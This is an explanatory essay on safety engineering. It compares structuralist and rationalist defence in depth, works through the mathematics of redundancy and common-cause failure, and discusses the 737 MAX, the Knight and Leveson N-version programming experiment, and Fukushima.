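People who accept the need for layers disagree about when to require them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Defense in depth* defines the approach as one in which "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". In a 1999 letter, *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, the NRC's own expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, complained that regulators had sometimes used this principle arbitrarily, to avoid changes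 that risk calculations supported. An attached paper by J. N. Sorensen and three committee members named the two sides.

*Structuralists* ask what would happen if each barrier failed, and write the answers into regulations. They require a containment building and an emergency plan, however small the calculated chance of needing them. *Rationalists* start with numerical limits on a plant's risk. They use probabilistic risk assessment to identify sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate how often each will occur. They then add protection to compensate for what the calculation omits or leaves uncertain.

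Rationalists and structuralists can disagree about whether a reactor needs a containment building. The ACRS noted that if a reactor suffered core damage once in 10,000 years, a containment that failed in about half of such accidents would generally be enough to meet the NRC's goal for early deaths. It asked whether that was enough defence in depth, and proposed that the answer should depend on the uncertainty of the estimate as well as its size. If the uncertainty exceeded a set limit, the designer would have to improve the containment or make a large release so unlikely that more uncertainty was tolerable. The committee acknowledged that a rationalist might conceivably find that a reactor met the limits with no containment at all, whereas a structuralist would refuse to license such a reactor.

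Rationalists can point to failures of the structuralist method. Sorensen and colleagues thought it had imposed excessive burdens in some cases and missed some significant accidents, because engineers examined barriers one by one without analysing the plant as a whole. Risk assessment revealed one such accident, in which coolant could escape through another system connected to the reactor.

Risk calculations also have gaps. Fire risk assessments at the time ignored the damage that smoke can do to equipment, so the ACRS wanted barriers against smoke regardless of the calculated risk. INSAG-10 adds that software, organisational culture and some kinds of human error are hard to quantify. Boeing's estimate for its 787 battery looked precise but was too low by a factor of hundreds.

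Sorensen and colleagues suggested a compromise in which regulators would keep the broad structure as a principle, including the balance between preventing accidents and limiting their effects, and use calculation to decide what each part needs. They expected the rationalist view to provide the better foundation eventually, once models covered most of what matters. They also admitted that neither view has a reliable test for when there is enough protection. Engineers can ask "What if this fails?" indefinitely, and they can't calculate the size of an omission they haven't noticed.

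Small modular reactors have since challenged the 1999 compromise. They hold less radioactive material than large reactors and rely more on natural processes such as convection, so in Kletz's terms they partly minimise the hazard. Some designers claim that severe accidents would be about a tenth as frequent as the targets for large plants. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), an addendum to INSAG-10, allows such designs to use lighter measures and acknowledges that "core melt" means little for some of them. But it states that every design must start from all five levels and that no designer may claim to have eliminated one. Emergency planning must stay, partly because the analysis behind the other levels may be wrong. This position is close to the 1999 compromise, in which the structure is fixed and the detail is calculated.

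### Two out of three

The layers in INSAG-10 do different jobs, but redundancy can also mean several copies doing the same job. In 1956, when computers contained thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a system built this way could be more reliable than its parts. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave.

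The simplest case has three copies, any two of which can outvote the other. Let R be the probability that one copy works throughout a task, and suppose that the copies fail independently. The probability that all three work is R³. The probability that exactly two work is 3R²(1 − R), because any one of the three could be the copy that fails. Adding these gives

P(system works) = R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

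If a single copy's reliability, R, is 0.99, the voting system's reliability is 0.9997. A single copy fails once in 100 tasks, and the voting system fails about once in 3,400.

Voting does not always help. Subtracting R from the formula gives the gain over a single copy:

(3R² − 2R³) − R = R(1 − R)(2R − 1)

This is positive when R is above 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative below it. When each copy is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong.

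These formulas assume a perfect voter. If the voter works with probability V, and the system cannot work without it, the whole system works with probability V(3R² − 2R³). The last column of the table uses V = 0.999.

| One copy | Three copies, perfect voter | Three copies, voter at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.9987 |
| 0.90 | 0.9720 | 0.9710 |
| 0.50 | 0.5000 | 0.4995 |
| 0.40 | 0.3520 | 0.3516 |

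In the top row, the voter causes about three-quarters of the remaining failures. If the voter were only as reliable as each copy, at 0.99, the system would work with probability 0.9897, so a single copy with no voter would be more reliable. Designers can triplicate the voter too, but something must then combine the voters' outputs. Designers try to make that final part much simpler than the copies.

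The benefit of voting also depends on how long the task lasts. Suppose each copy fails at a constant rate and lasts 10,000 hours on average, and nobody repairs it. Over a task of 100 hours, R is about 0.99 and voting helps greatly. After about 6,900 hours, R has fallen to 0.5, and from then on a single copy is more likely to be working than the group of three. The group also has a shorter average life, about 8,300 hours, because it stops when the second copy fails. Triplication therefore suits short tasks, or equipment repaired between tasks.

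Voting also balances missed hazards against false alarms. If either of two detectors can shut down a plant, the plant stays protected when one fails, but a false alarm from either stops production. Requiring both to agree makes false shutdowns rare, but one failed detector then disables the protection. Requiring two of three detectors to agree tolerates either one failed detector or one false alarm. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and the chance of a single cause defeating all three can easily exceed the remaining 0.0003.

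### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, its angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when this angle became too high. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

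On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed soon after take-off, MCAS again pushed the nose down, and 157 people died. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX.

Boeing had treated the crew as the backup, assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a false activation. It had also intended every MAX to show a warning when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, which most aircraft did not have.

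The redesigned software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off if they differ by more than a few degrees. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flights. The original MCAS would act on false data that often. If the sensors fail independently, the redesigned version could act on false data at most once in 10 billion flights, when both sensors are wrong together, but it would switch off about once in 50,000 flights. That is a good trade because an airliner rarely needs MCAS and a crew can fly without it.

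Comparing two sensors can reveal that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. European regulators wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data, and Boeing agreed to develop a "synthetic" one that estimates the angle from other flight data. In December 2022, the US Congress required such a system. Airlines must have it on MAX aircraft already in service within three years after the FAA certifies the largest model, the MAX 10.

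The accidents are strong evidence against letting one sensor control something so powerful, but weaker evidence that redundancy is a complete remedy, because Boeing made other changes at the same time. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and it can no longer move the tail further than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the control column. These limits would reduce the harm even if both sensors were wrong. An engineer who follows Kletz would also ask whether a different shape or engine position could have made MCAS unnecessary.

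### When extra parts do harm

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that redundancy can make a system harder to understand. Downer cites his view that the Space Shuttle had so many backups that even its designers could not fully predict its behaviour. Every spare also needs something to detect a failure and adjust the rest of the system. When an airliner loses an engine, other equipment may have to cut the fuel, move the rudder and make up for the missing thrust. In 1989 the crew of a British Midland 737 shut down the healthy engine instead of the failing one, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England.

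Failures can also spread. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. An engine therefore explodes with probability 0.01 and fails quietly with probability 0.09. With n engines, the probability of losing the aircraft is

P(loss) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ

The first two terms give the chance of at least one explosion, and the last gives the chance that every engine fails quietly. The total is 2.8% for two engines and 3.9% for four, so the four-engine aircraft is more dangerous. But if only one failure in 100 is an explosion, the total is about 1.2% for two engines and 0.4% for four, so the extra engines make the aircraft safer. Redundancy improves safety here only when designers have also stopped one failure from damaging everything else. Aviation regulators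 therefore require casings that can contain broken fan blades. In July 1989, however, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems.

Backups can also hide faults. In 1995 the FAA criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control, in which a backup part did so little in normal flight that it could fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a standby pump fails on average once in 10 years. It will be broken about 5% of the time if it is tested yearly, and about 0.4% if it is tested monthly. Testing largely answers this objection, but the owner has to keep paying for it long after the backup is installed.

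### How people respond to backups

The political scientist Scott Sagan extended the criticism to organisations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the facilities less secure. A single cause may defeat several guards at once. Guards may shirk because each expects the others to act, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

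The loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986, suggests that having a backup can make people overconfident. NASA knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets had problems, but each had a second seal behind it, and no failure had yet breached both. This reassured engineers and managers. Downer thinks confidence in the backup may partly explain the decision to launch.

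Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit, and Sagan acknowledged this. Bunn nevertheless suggested further ways in which expansion could backfire, such as guards no longer feeling valued, and cited interviews as some evidence of such effects at American plants. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple, growing security force, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how common it is among real guards.

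Managers can also reduce these effects. An airline must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine before it may fly twin-engined aircraft far out over an ocean. Such rules weaken Sagan's case against redundancy in general, and support the view that organisations have to design redundancy as carefully as equipment.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a more basic objection in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003). Redundancy protects against the failure of parts, but she points out that serious accidents have happened while every part worked exactly as specified. The engineers who designed an elevator for American missile silos planned for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, but did not consider that a crew would have to lower it again after a test. On the first attempt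 to lower one, the drive held until the last five feet, then the missile fell and destroyed the silo. Extra counterweights built to the same specification would have had the same flaw.

Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators. *Basic Design for Safety Principles* (Leveson, 2006) puts eliminating hazards first, as Kletz did. She considers backups useful, but warns that they add complexity, can activate when they are not wanted, and encourage false confidence.

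Leveson's objection applies more strongly to copies than to layers. A second elevator drive of the same design would share the wrong assumption, but distance between the silo and its crew would protect them whatever had made the missile fall. A containment building can likewise limit a release whether a broken pump or a mistaken procedure damaged the core. Defenders of layers can accept her account of accidents and use it as an argument for levels 4 and 5. Their case is weaker when a layer itself depends on the mistaken assumption, as Boeing's reliance on pilots did.

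### Certifying what nobody can measure

Downer, who studies how regulators judge technology, accepts that redundancy makes systems safer but objects to what regulators claim to know because of it. The FAA expects a safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous running. No laboratory can test for that, so engineers calculate it instead. If they can show that one unit fails once in 10,000 tasks, they can multiply the probabilities and report that two units will fail together once in 100 million.

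The argument for layers is valid only if the units fail independently, and engineers cannot measure independence to that precision either. Testing the pair together and counting joint failures would take as many hours as they had hoped to avoid. Different designs help, but the teams behind them may share the same training and the same idea of normal conditions. The argument requires 900 tests instead of 3 million, but Downer objects that it replaces the missing tests with an assumption about how the layers fail.

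Downer also notes that regulators assess the crew separately from the aircraft. A manufacturer can therefore have the pilot manage the backups to avoid proving that a device could do so reliably, even though this may not make the aircraft safer. Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS shows that safety can depend heavily on this division.

The best reply is that airliners have generally proved as safe as regulators predicted. Downer agrees, but attributes this mainly to experience, since regulators have detailed records of earlier aircraft and require new ones to resemble them closely. Leveson explains aviation's success similarly, and adds that nuclear power also changes its basic designs slowly. She notes that nuclear engineers had treated their barriers as independent because the barriers worked on different physical principles, and that replacing physical devices with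 software undermines this justification. When a technology changes quickly, regulators have less experience to rely on, so the argument for its safety depends more on the assumption that layers fail independently.

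## Do copies and layers fail together?

Engineers on both sides accept that a second protection usually helps, but they disagree about how much, because it may fail together with the first. A designer can reasonably leave the hazard in place if the second protection makes failure a thousand times rarer, but removing the hazard is much more attractive if the second protection only halves the failure rate.

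### The beta factor

The nuclear industry published its first guidance on modelling common-cause failures in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The simplest model uses a single number, the *beta factor* (β), which is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables its copies. If one component fails with probability p, and its remaining failures are independent of the copy's, then

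P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each copy fails once in 1,000 demands (p = 0.001) and 5% of those failures come from a shared cause (β = 0.05), both copies fail together about 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the time, or once in 20,000 demands. If the copies failed independently, the rate would be 10⁻⁶, or once in a million. The shared cause therefore makes losing both about 50 times as likely. A third copy would hardly help, because in this model the shared cause disables it too.

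The 5% in this example may be too low. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites hardware data that put β between 7% and 40%. He also repeats a calculation for a system that needs two of its three components to work and is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands. With a realistic allowance for shared causes, each can fail only about five times.

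Littlewood doubts that β stays constant as components improve. Suppose engineers make the component in the first example ten times more reliable, so p falls to 0.0001. If β is still 0.05, the pair also becomes about ten times more reliable. But the engineers may have removed only the failures that affected one copy at a time. The shared failures would then still occur 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the time, β would have risen to 0.5, and the pair would be hardly more reliable than before. Littlewood found little hard evidence about which of these happens in practice.

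Nuclear analysts now mostly use more detailed models, such as alpha factors, which describe how often a failure involves one, two or more members of a group. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, examine a version that accounts for the cause of each failure. Analysts must decide which components belong in the same group, and the NRC has warned that uncertainty about such modelling can also lead them to overestimate common-cause failure.

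### Why separate copies still fail together

The beta factor measures how often copies fail together but doesn't explain why. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, proved that β is generally not zero even when nothing connects the copies, with no shared power supply, no shared room and no contact between the people who made them.

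They imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the probability that a drawn program fails on demand x. Mathematically, θ is a fragility curve. A given program normally either always fails on a given input or never does, so for software the probability comes from not knowing which program was drawn. Littlewood describes a similar model that Hughes built in 1987 for identical hardware such as pumps, where θ depends on the conditions in which a pump has to start.

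Suppose two copies face the same demand x, and nothing else connects them. Each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The next demand is unknown, so this must be averaged over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

The letter E stands for that average. The variance of θ, which measures how much θ differs between demands, is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

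P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the estimate engineers get by squaring the failure rate of one copy, and the second, a variance, is the error in that estimate. A variance cannot be negative, so the true figure is never lower than the estimate, and the two are equal only if every demand is equally likely to make a copy fail.

This example uses invented numbers to show how large the error can be. One demand in 1,000 is harsh and has a 50% chance of breaking a component. Each of the other demands has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking it.

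| Kind of demand | Share of demands | One copy fails | Both copies fail | Share × one | Share × both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All | 100% | | | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

One copy fails on 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ of demands. If copies failed independently, two would fail together on 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ of demands, but they actually do so on 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, almost 1,000 times as often. Adding the second copy nearly eliminates failures on ordinary demands but only halves failures on harsh demands, which account for most of the total. Each further copy halves the failures on harsh demands again, so it would take 12 copies to reach the rate expected of two independent ones.

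These calculations assume that one working copy is enough. A system that relies on a majority vote of three copies gains almost nothing, because the majority fails on half of the harsh demands, as a single copy does.

A component's overall failure rate doesn't show how often two copies will fail together. Another component might have the same overall rate, 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, but fail equally often on every kind of demand. Two copies of it really would fail together only 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ of the time, because one copy's failure would not make the other's more likely. In the example with harsh demands, if one copy fails, the demand was very probably harsh, so the other copy fails with probability 0.49.

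Eckhardt and Lee had no data on the real shape of θ, so they tried several invented ones. In one, a single program failed twice in 10,000 inputs, and the goal was a majority vote that failed less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but under the model 17 were needed. Adding programs to a majority vote makes it more likely to fail on inputs that most programmers would get wrong. In one of their examples, seven programs were more reliable than any larger number.

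The error from assuming independence can also be small. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, with the conditions equally likely. The probability that both land tails is 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. Their proof shows that some dependence is almost unavoidable, but engineers need data to tell whether it matters for a particular system.

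### Designs that find different demands hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every program came from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each program to come from a different one, for example because the teams had to use different programming languages or testing methods. There are then two curves, θ_A and θ_B, and

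P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Cov is the covariance. It is positive if the demands that are hard for one design tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two designs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of the harsh demands in the example involve heat and half involve vibration. Each design below fails 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ of the time on its own.

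| Design A fails (heat, vibration) | Design B fails (heat, vibration) | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1, 0.00001 | 0.00001, 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

In the last row, the pair fails about 26 times less often than it would if the two designs failed independently. In the middle row, the designs also have very different weaknesses, but the pair fails almost 350 times more often than it would with independent failures. If one design always fails under heat and the other always fails under vibration, each can fail on no more than about 1 in 4,000 of the other's problem demands for the pair to do as well as independent designs.

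Engineers rarely know enough about their designs to predict a negative correlation between failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, mention one experiment that found such a correlation, but they call it rather contrived and see no current way to justify assuming one in a real application. They still expect that using different development methods will work better than letting differences arise by chance, if the methods are equally good. If the second method is much worse, two programs written by the better method may be more reliable than one written by each.

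Diversity can also weaken other protections. Airbus used multiple versions of the flight control software on each A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the software teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor in their flight controls.

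The same reasoning applies to layers that do different jobs. A pump and a containment building have separate fragility curves, but they can still fail together if the same demand is severe for both. Littlewood and colleagues therefore want positive evidence before anyone claims that protections with different functions rarely fail together.

### Twenty-seven programs

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write N programs to the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer. Its supporters hoped that the teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

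Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs, each of which had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They first corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier project had exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the 241 results that each program gave per test with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

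Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. Chance would usually move that count by about 11 either way, and the observed count differed from it by about 100 times that amount. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, which required a difference of only 2.33 times the usual variation.

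On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed. That suggests a θ of about 0.3 for those inputs, although the average over all inputs was 0.0007. Eckhardt and Lee's model requires this kind of variation. The students' questionnaires also suggested it, since they named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as difficult.

Some mistakes appeared in several programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so the shared failures did not come from classmates thinking alike. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems also made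 several of the shared mistakes.

### The dispute over the experiment

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process, and that a rigorous one would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They also objected that the problem was too small to allow much diversity and that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and they said a later experiment at UCLA had found hardly any identical faults.

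In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not tested statistically whether programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, and many had done so in their own experiment, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. They also said that UCLA's 64-page specification had prescribed many of the algorithms, leaving programmers less room to differ. Their own specification was much shorter because it left those choices open.

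Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a replication led by NASA, in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. Eckhardt and colleagues reported the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, that group included one of their critics and also found that the programs didn't fail independently.

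The replication counters the claim that a better process would have produced independence, but other criticisms remain. Students wrote the programs in all these experiments, and the programs were tiny by industrial standards. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other applications. They also thought that professionals might make similar mistakes more often than students, but had no data to show it.

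### Diversity helped anyway

Littlewood and colleagues point out that the experiment also showed a large benefit from diverse software, although many readers treated it as proof that such software was useless. The table uses failure rates from Knight and Leveson's reply. The last column applies the usual voting formula, 3p² − 2p³, to the average failure rate p of one program. This is only approximate because it ignores differences between programs.

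| Experiment | Programs | Tests | One program fails | Three with a vote fail | Three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 0.0000015 |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Kelly (UCLA) | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting made failure about 17 times rarer, but the voting groups failed nearly 30 times as often as they would have if their programs had failed independently. In NASA's experiment, voting made failure about 30 times rarer, and the groups failed only about twice as often as they would have with independent failures. Kelly's programs failed so often that voting would have helped little even if their failures had been independent, though Knight and Leveson noted that he may have chosen difficult test cases. The effect of dependence therefore varied widely, even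 among small programs written by students.

Another experiment, by Anderson and colleagues, used professional programmers. A second program took over when a check rejected the first one's output, which prevented about 70% of the failures that the first program would have caused alone. In every controlled experiment that Littlewood and colleagues knew of, systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions.

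These averages can mislead a designer who is building one system, because some of Knight and Leveson's groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The results also don't show whether a second program is a better use of money than more work on the first. Littlewood and colleagues note that testing has diminishing returns, because it tends to first find the faults that cause frequent failures, so a second program can be worth its cost even if it shares many weaknesses with the first. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a further trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

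The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes new experiments with many versions of a program, now that language models can write them cheaply. Errors can be correlated among AI models too.

### The generators at Fukushima Daiichi

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear station in Japan, shows how one demand can defeat both redundant copies and the layers behind them. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the station's outside power. The three operating reactors shut down, and the emergency diesel generators started automatically and kept the cooling systems running, according to the *Accident Review* by TEPCO, the station's operator. About 41 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami began to flood the site.

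The water disabled nearly all the generators. Only an air-cooled one at reactor 6 continued to supply power, and staff later used it for reactor 5 too. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted. According to a summary on the website of ICSF, an organisation that supports fishworkers, the IAEA found that the station's generators, battery rooms and switchgear (the equipment that distributes electricity) were not protected against tsunami flooding.

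The generators had survived the earthquake, so their record up to that point supported the case for copies. Their fragility to flooding was very different. Water that stayed below a certain height harmed none of them, while water above it disabled almost all. In the extreme case where every demand breaks either all copies or none, θ is always 0 or 1. Then θ² equals θ, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]

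and two copies fail exactly as often as one, as would 20. The UK's flight-plan converter and its identical backup had the same problem with the French Bee message.

The station's generators had some diversity in cooling. Most used seawater, but three used air and did not need the pumps on the shore. Two of those three stayed above the water but could not deliver power because the flood reached their switchgear. Air cooling protected the generators against the loss of the pumps, but they still depended on equipment in low-lying rooms.

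The next layer was batteries, which work on a different principle from diesel engines and should have powered instruments and controls when the generators stopped. At reactors 1, 2 and 4, the flood disabled the battery supply as well. Reactor 3 kept its batteries for longer, but it had lost its main source of power. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of outside power, generators and batteries would have missed that one earthquake and the wave it caused could disable all three.

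A beta factor would have helped only if it had accounted for large tsunamis. Engineers could not have learned what happens when seawater fills the room from records of generators that failed to start because of bad fuel or poor maintenance. But the danger was foreseeable. According to ICSF's summary, TEPCO had increased its estimates of how high a tsunami could be but took no interim measures, and the Japanese regulator did not require it to act promptly. The accident supports careful design of layers as much as removing the hazard. A station on higher ground would have avoided the flood, but generators and switchgear placed well above the water would also have stayed dry.

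### Evidence for independence

Knight and Leveson needed only about 1,255 joint failures to reject independence, but establishing independence takes far more evidence. Suppose designs A and B each fail on 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, as in the earlier example. If they are independent, B must fail no more often when A fails than when A works. To show this at 95% confidence, engineers would need to observe about 5,900 failures of A, with B working every time. Since A fails about once in 2,000 demands, this would take about 11.5 million demands in ordinary service. Testing the pair directly for a failure rate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ would take just as many, so assuming independence saves work only if other evidence supports it.

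Engineers can gather some of that evidence by checking whether the copies share a design, supplier, installer, maintenance crew, software, power source or location. They then separate the copies where they can. Each separation prevents a particular kind of joint failure, which is a good reason to expect a lower β. It doesn't show that β is zero, because Eckhardt and Lee proved that copies with nothing in common except the demands they face can still fail together.

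Engineers can also divide the demands into classes and test each component on each class, with extra tests on the harsh ones. In the earlier example, testing a component on 100 harsh demands would show that about half of them break it, and engineers could then calculate that a pair will fail about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ of the time. Testing two designs this way shows whether the same classes are hard for both. This is probably the most useful evidence that engineers can realistically collect. However, if some demands within a class are harder than others, copies of one design will fail together more often than the class average suggests. Engineers also can't test a class they haven't thought of.

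Testing the whole system avoids assuming that copies or layers fail independently, but it works only for modest reliability targets. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands requires about 46,000 realistic test demands without a failure. Engineers completed a test on this scale for the protection software of the Sizewell B reactor in England.

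Without such evidence, the safest assumption is that a pair is only as reliable as its better member. This holds when either member is enough on its own and no part that combines or switches between them can fail. Any further benefit is real but unmeasured. Regulators took a similar view of the Airbus flight controls, whose certification did not rely on the use of different software versions. The accepted guidelines for civil aviation software let a manufacturer claim credit for diversity only if it demonstrates the specific benefit it claims.

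## When to filter the inputs and when to duplicate the component

A designer who knows how often a component fails on each kind of demand can calculate whether a filter or a second copy would help more. Take the component from the calculations of joint failure. One demand in 1,000 is harsh and breaks it half the time, and each ordinary demand has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking it, so it fails on 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ of all demands. Now put a filter in front of it that diverts 95% of the harsh demands to somewhere safe and lets everything else through:

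P(failure) = (0.001 × 0.05 × 0.5) + (0.999 × 0.00001) = 3.5 × 10⁻⁵

The filter makes failure almost 15 times rarer. A second identical copy only halves the failure rate, to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

Different numbers reverse the result. Suppose only one demand in a million is harsh, and harsh demands still break the component half the time, but ordinary demands break it once in 1,000. Nearly all failures then happen on ordinary demands, from causes mostly unrelated to the demand, such as a worn part or a loose connection. The same filter prevents only about one failure in 2,100, while a second copy makes failure about 800 times less likely.

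| | Harsh demands are 1 in 1,000 | Harsh demands are 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| With the filter | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| With a second copy | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| With both | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The right-hand column also shows that one measure can change how useful the other is. The filter prevents very few failures on its own, but it prevents about a fifth of those that remain after duplication. The second copy eliminates most of the random failures, so harsh demands cause a much larger share of the remaining ones.

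### The rule

The comparison depends on three quantities. Let s be the share of the component's failures that happen on harsh demands, and d the share of harsh demands that the filter diverts. The filter leaves a fraction 1 − sd of the original failures. Let c be the probability that a second copy fails on a demand that has just broken the first. The second copy leaves a fraction c of the original failures. The filter is therefore better when

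1 − sd < c

In the first example, s is 0.98, d is 0.95 and c is 0.49. The filter leaves 7% of the failures, compared with 49% for a second copy. A filter that caught only 52% of harsh demands would do as well as the copy. In the second example, the filter leaves 99.95% of the failures, compared with about 0.1% for the copy.

For rare failures, c is almost the same as the beta factor, and Littlewood cited values of 7% to 40% for hardware. A filter would have to prevent more than 93% of all failures to outperform a copy if c is 7%, and more than 60% if c is 40%. Few filters can do that for equipment that mostly fails through wear, so duplication is a reasonable first choice there. For identical copies of a program, c is close to 100%, so almost any filter that recognises some of the bad inputs will outperform another copy, as the UK flight-plan failure showed.

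The formula assumes that a filter is possible. If nobody can recognise the harsh demands in advance, or there is nowhere safe to send them, d is effectively zero.

| Where failures happen | Can a filter recognise and safely divert those demands? | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over demands | It makes little difference | A second copy |
| Concentrated on a few kinds of demand | Yes | A filter |
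| Concentrated on a few kinds of demand | No | Hardening, a different design, or removal at source |

Cost can change which option is better. A designer may sensibly choose a cheap filter that prevents 80% of failures over a second engine that prevents 90%. Costs also continue for as long as the equipment is in use. Carter (1986), in *Mechanical reliability by design*, argued that when loads and strengths vary, a part should have the safety margin that gives the lowest whole-life cost.

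### Rough and smooth loading

Mechanical engineers reached a similar rule by comparing loads with strengths. In *stress–strength interference*, a part fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Practical Reliability Engineering's *Load–Strength Interference* uses both words broadly, so a load can be a voltage or a temperature, and a strength can be a melting point. If L is the load and S the strength, then

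P(failure) = P(L > S) = ∫ f(x) G(x) dx

Here f(x) describes how often loads of size x occur, and G(x), a fragility curve, is the probability that a part is too weak to withstand them. The integral extends the calculation in the tables from two kinds of demand, harsh and ordinary, to a continuous range of loads.

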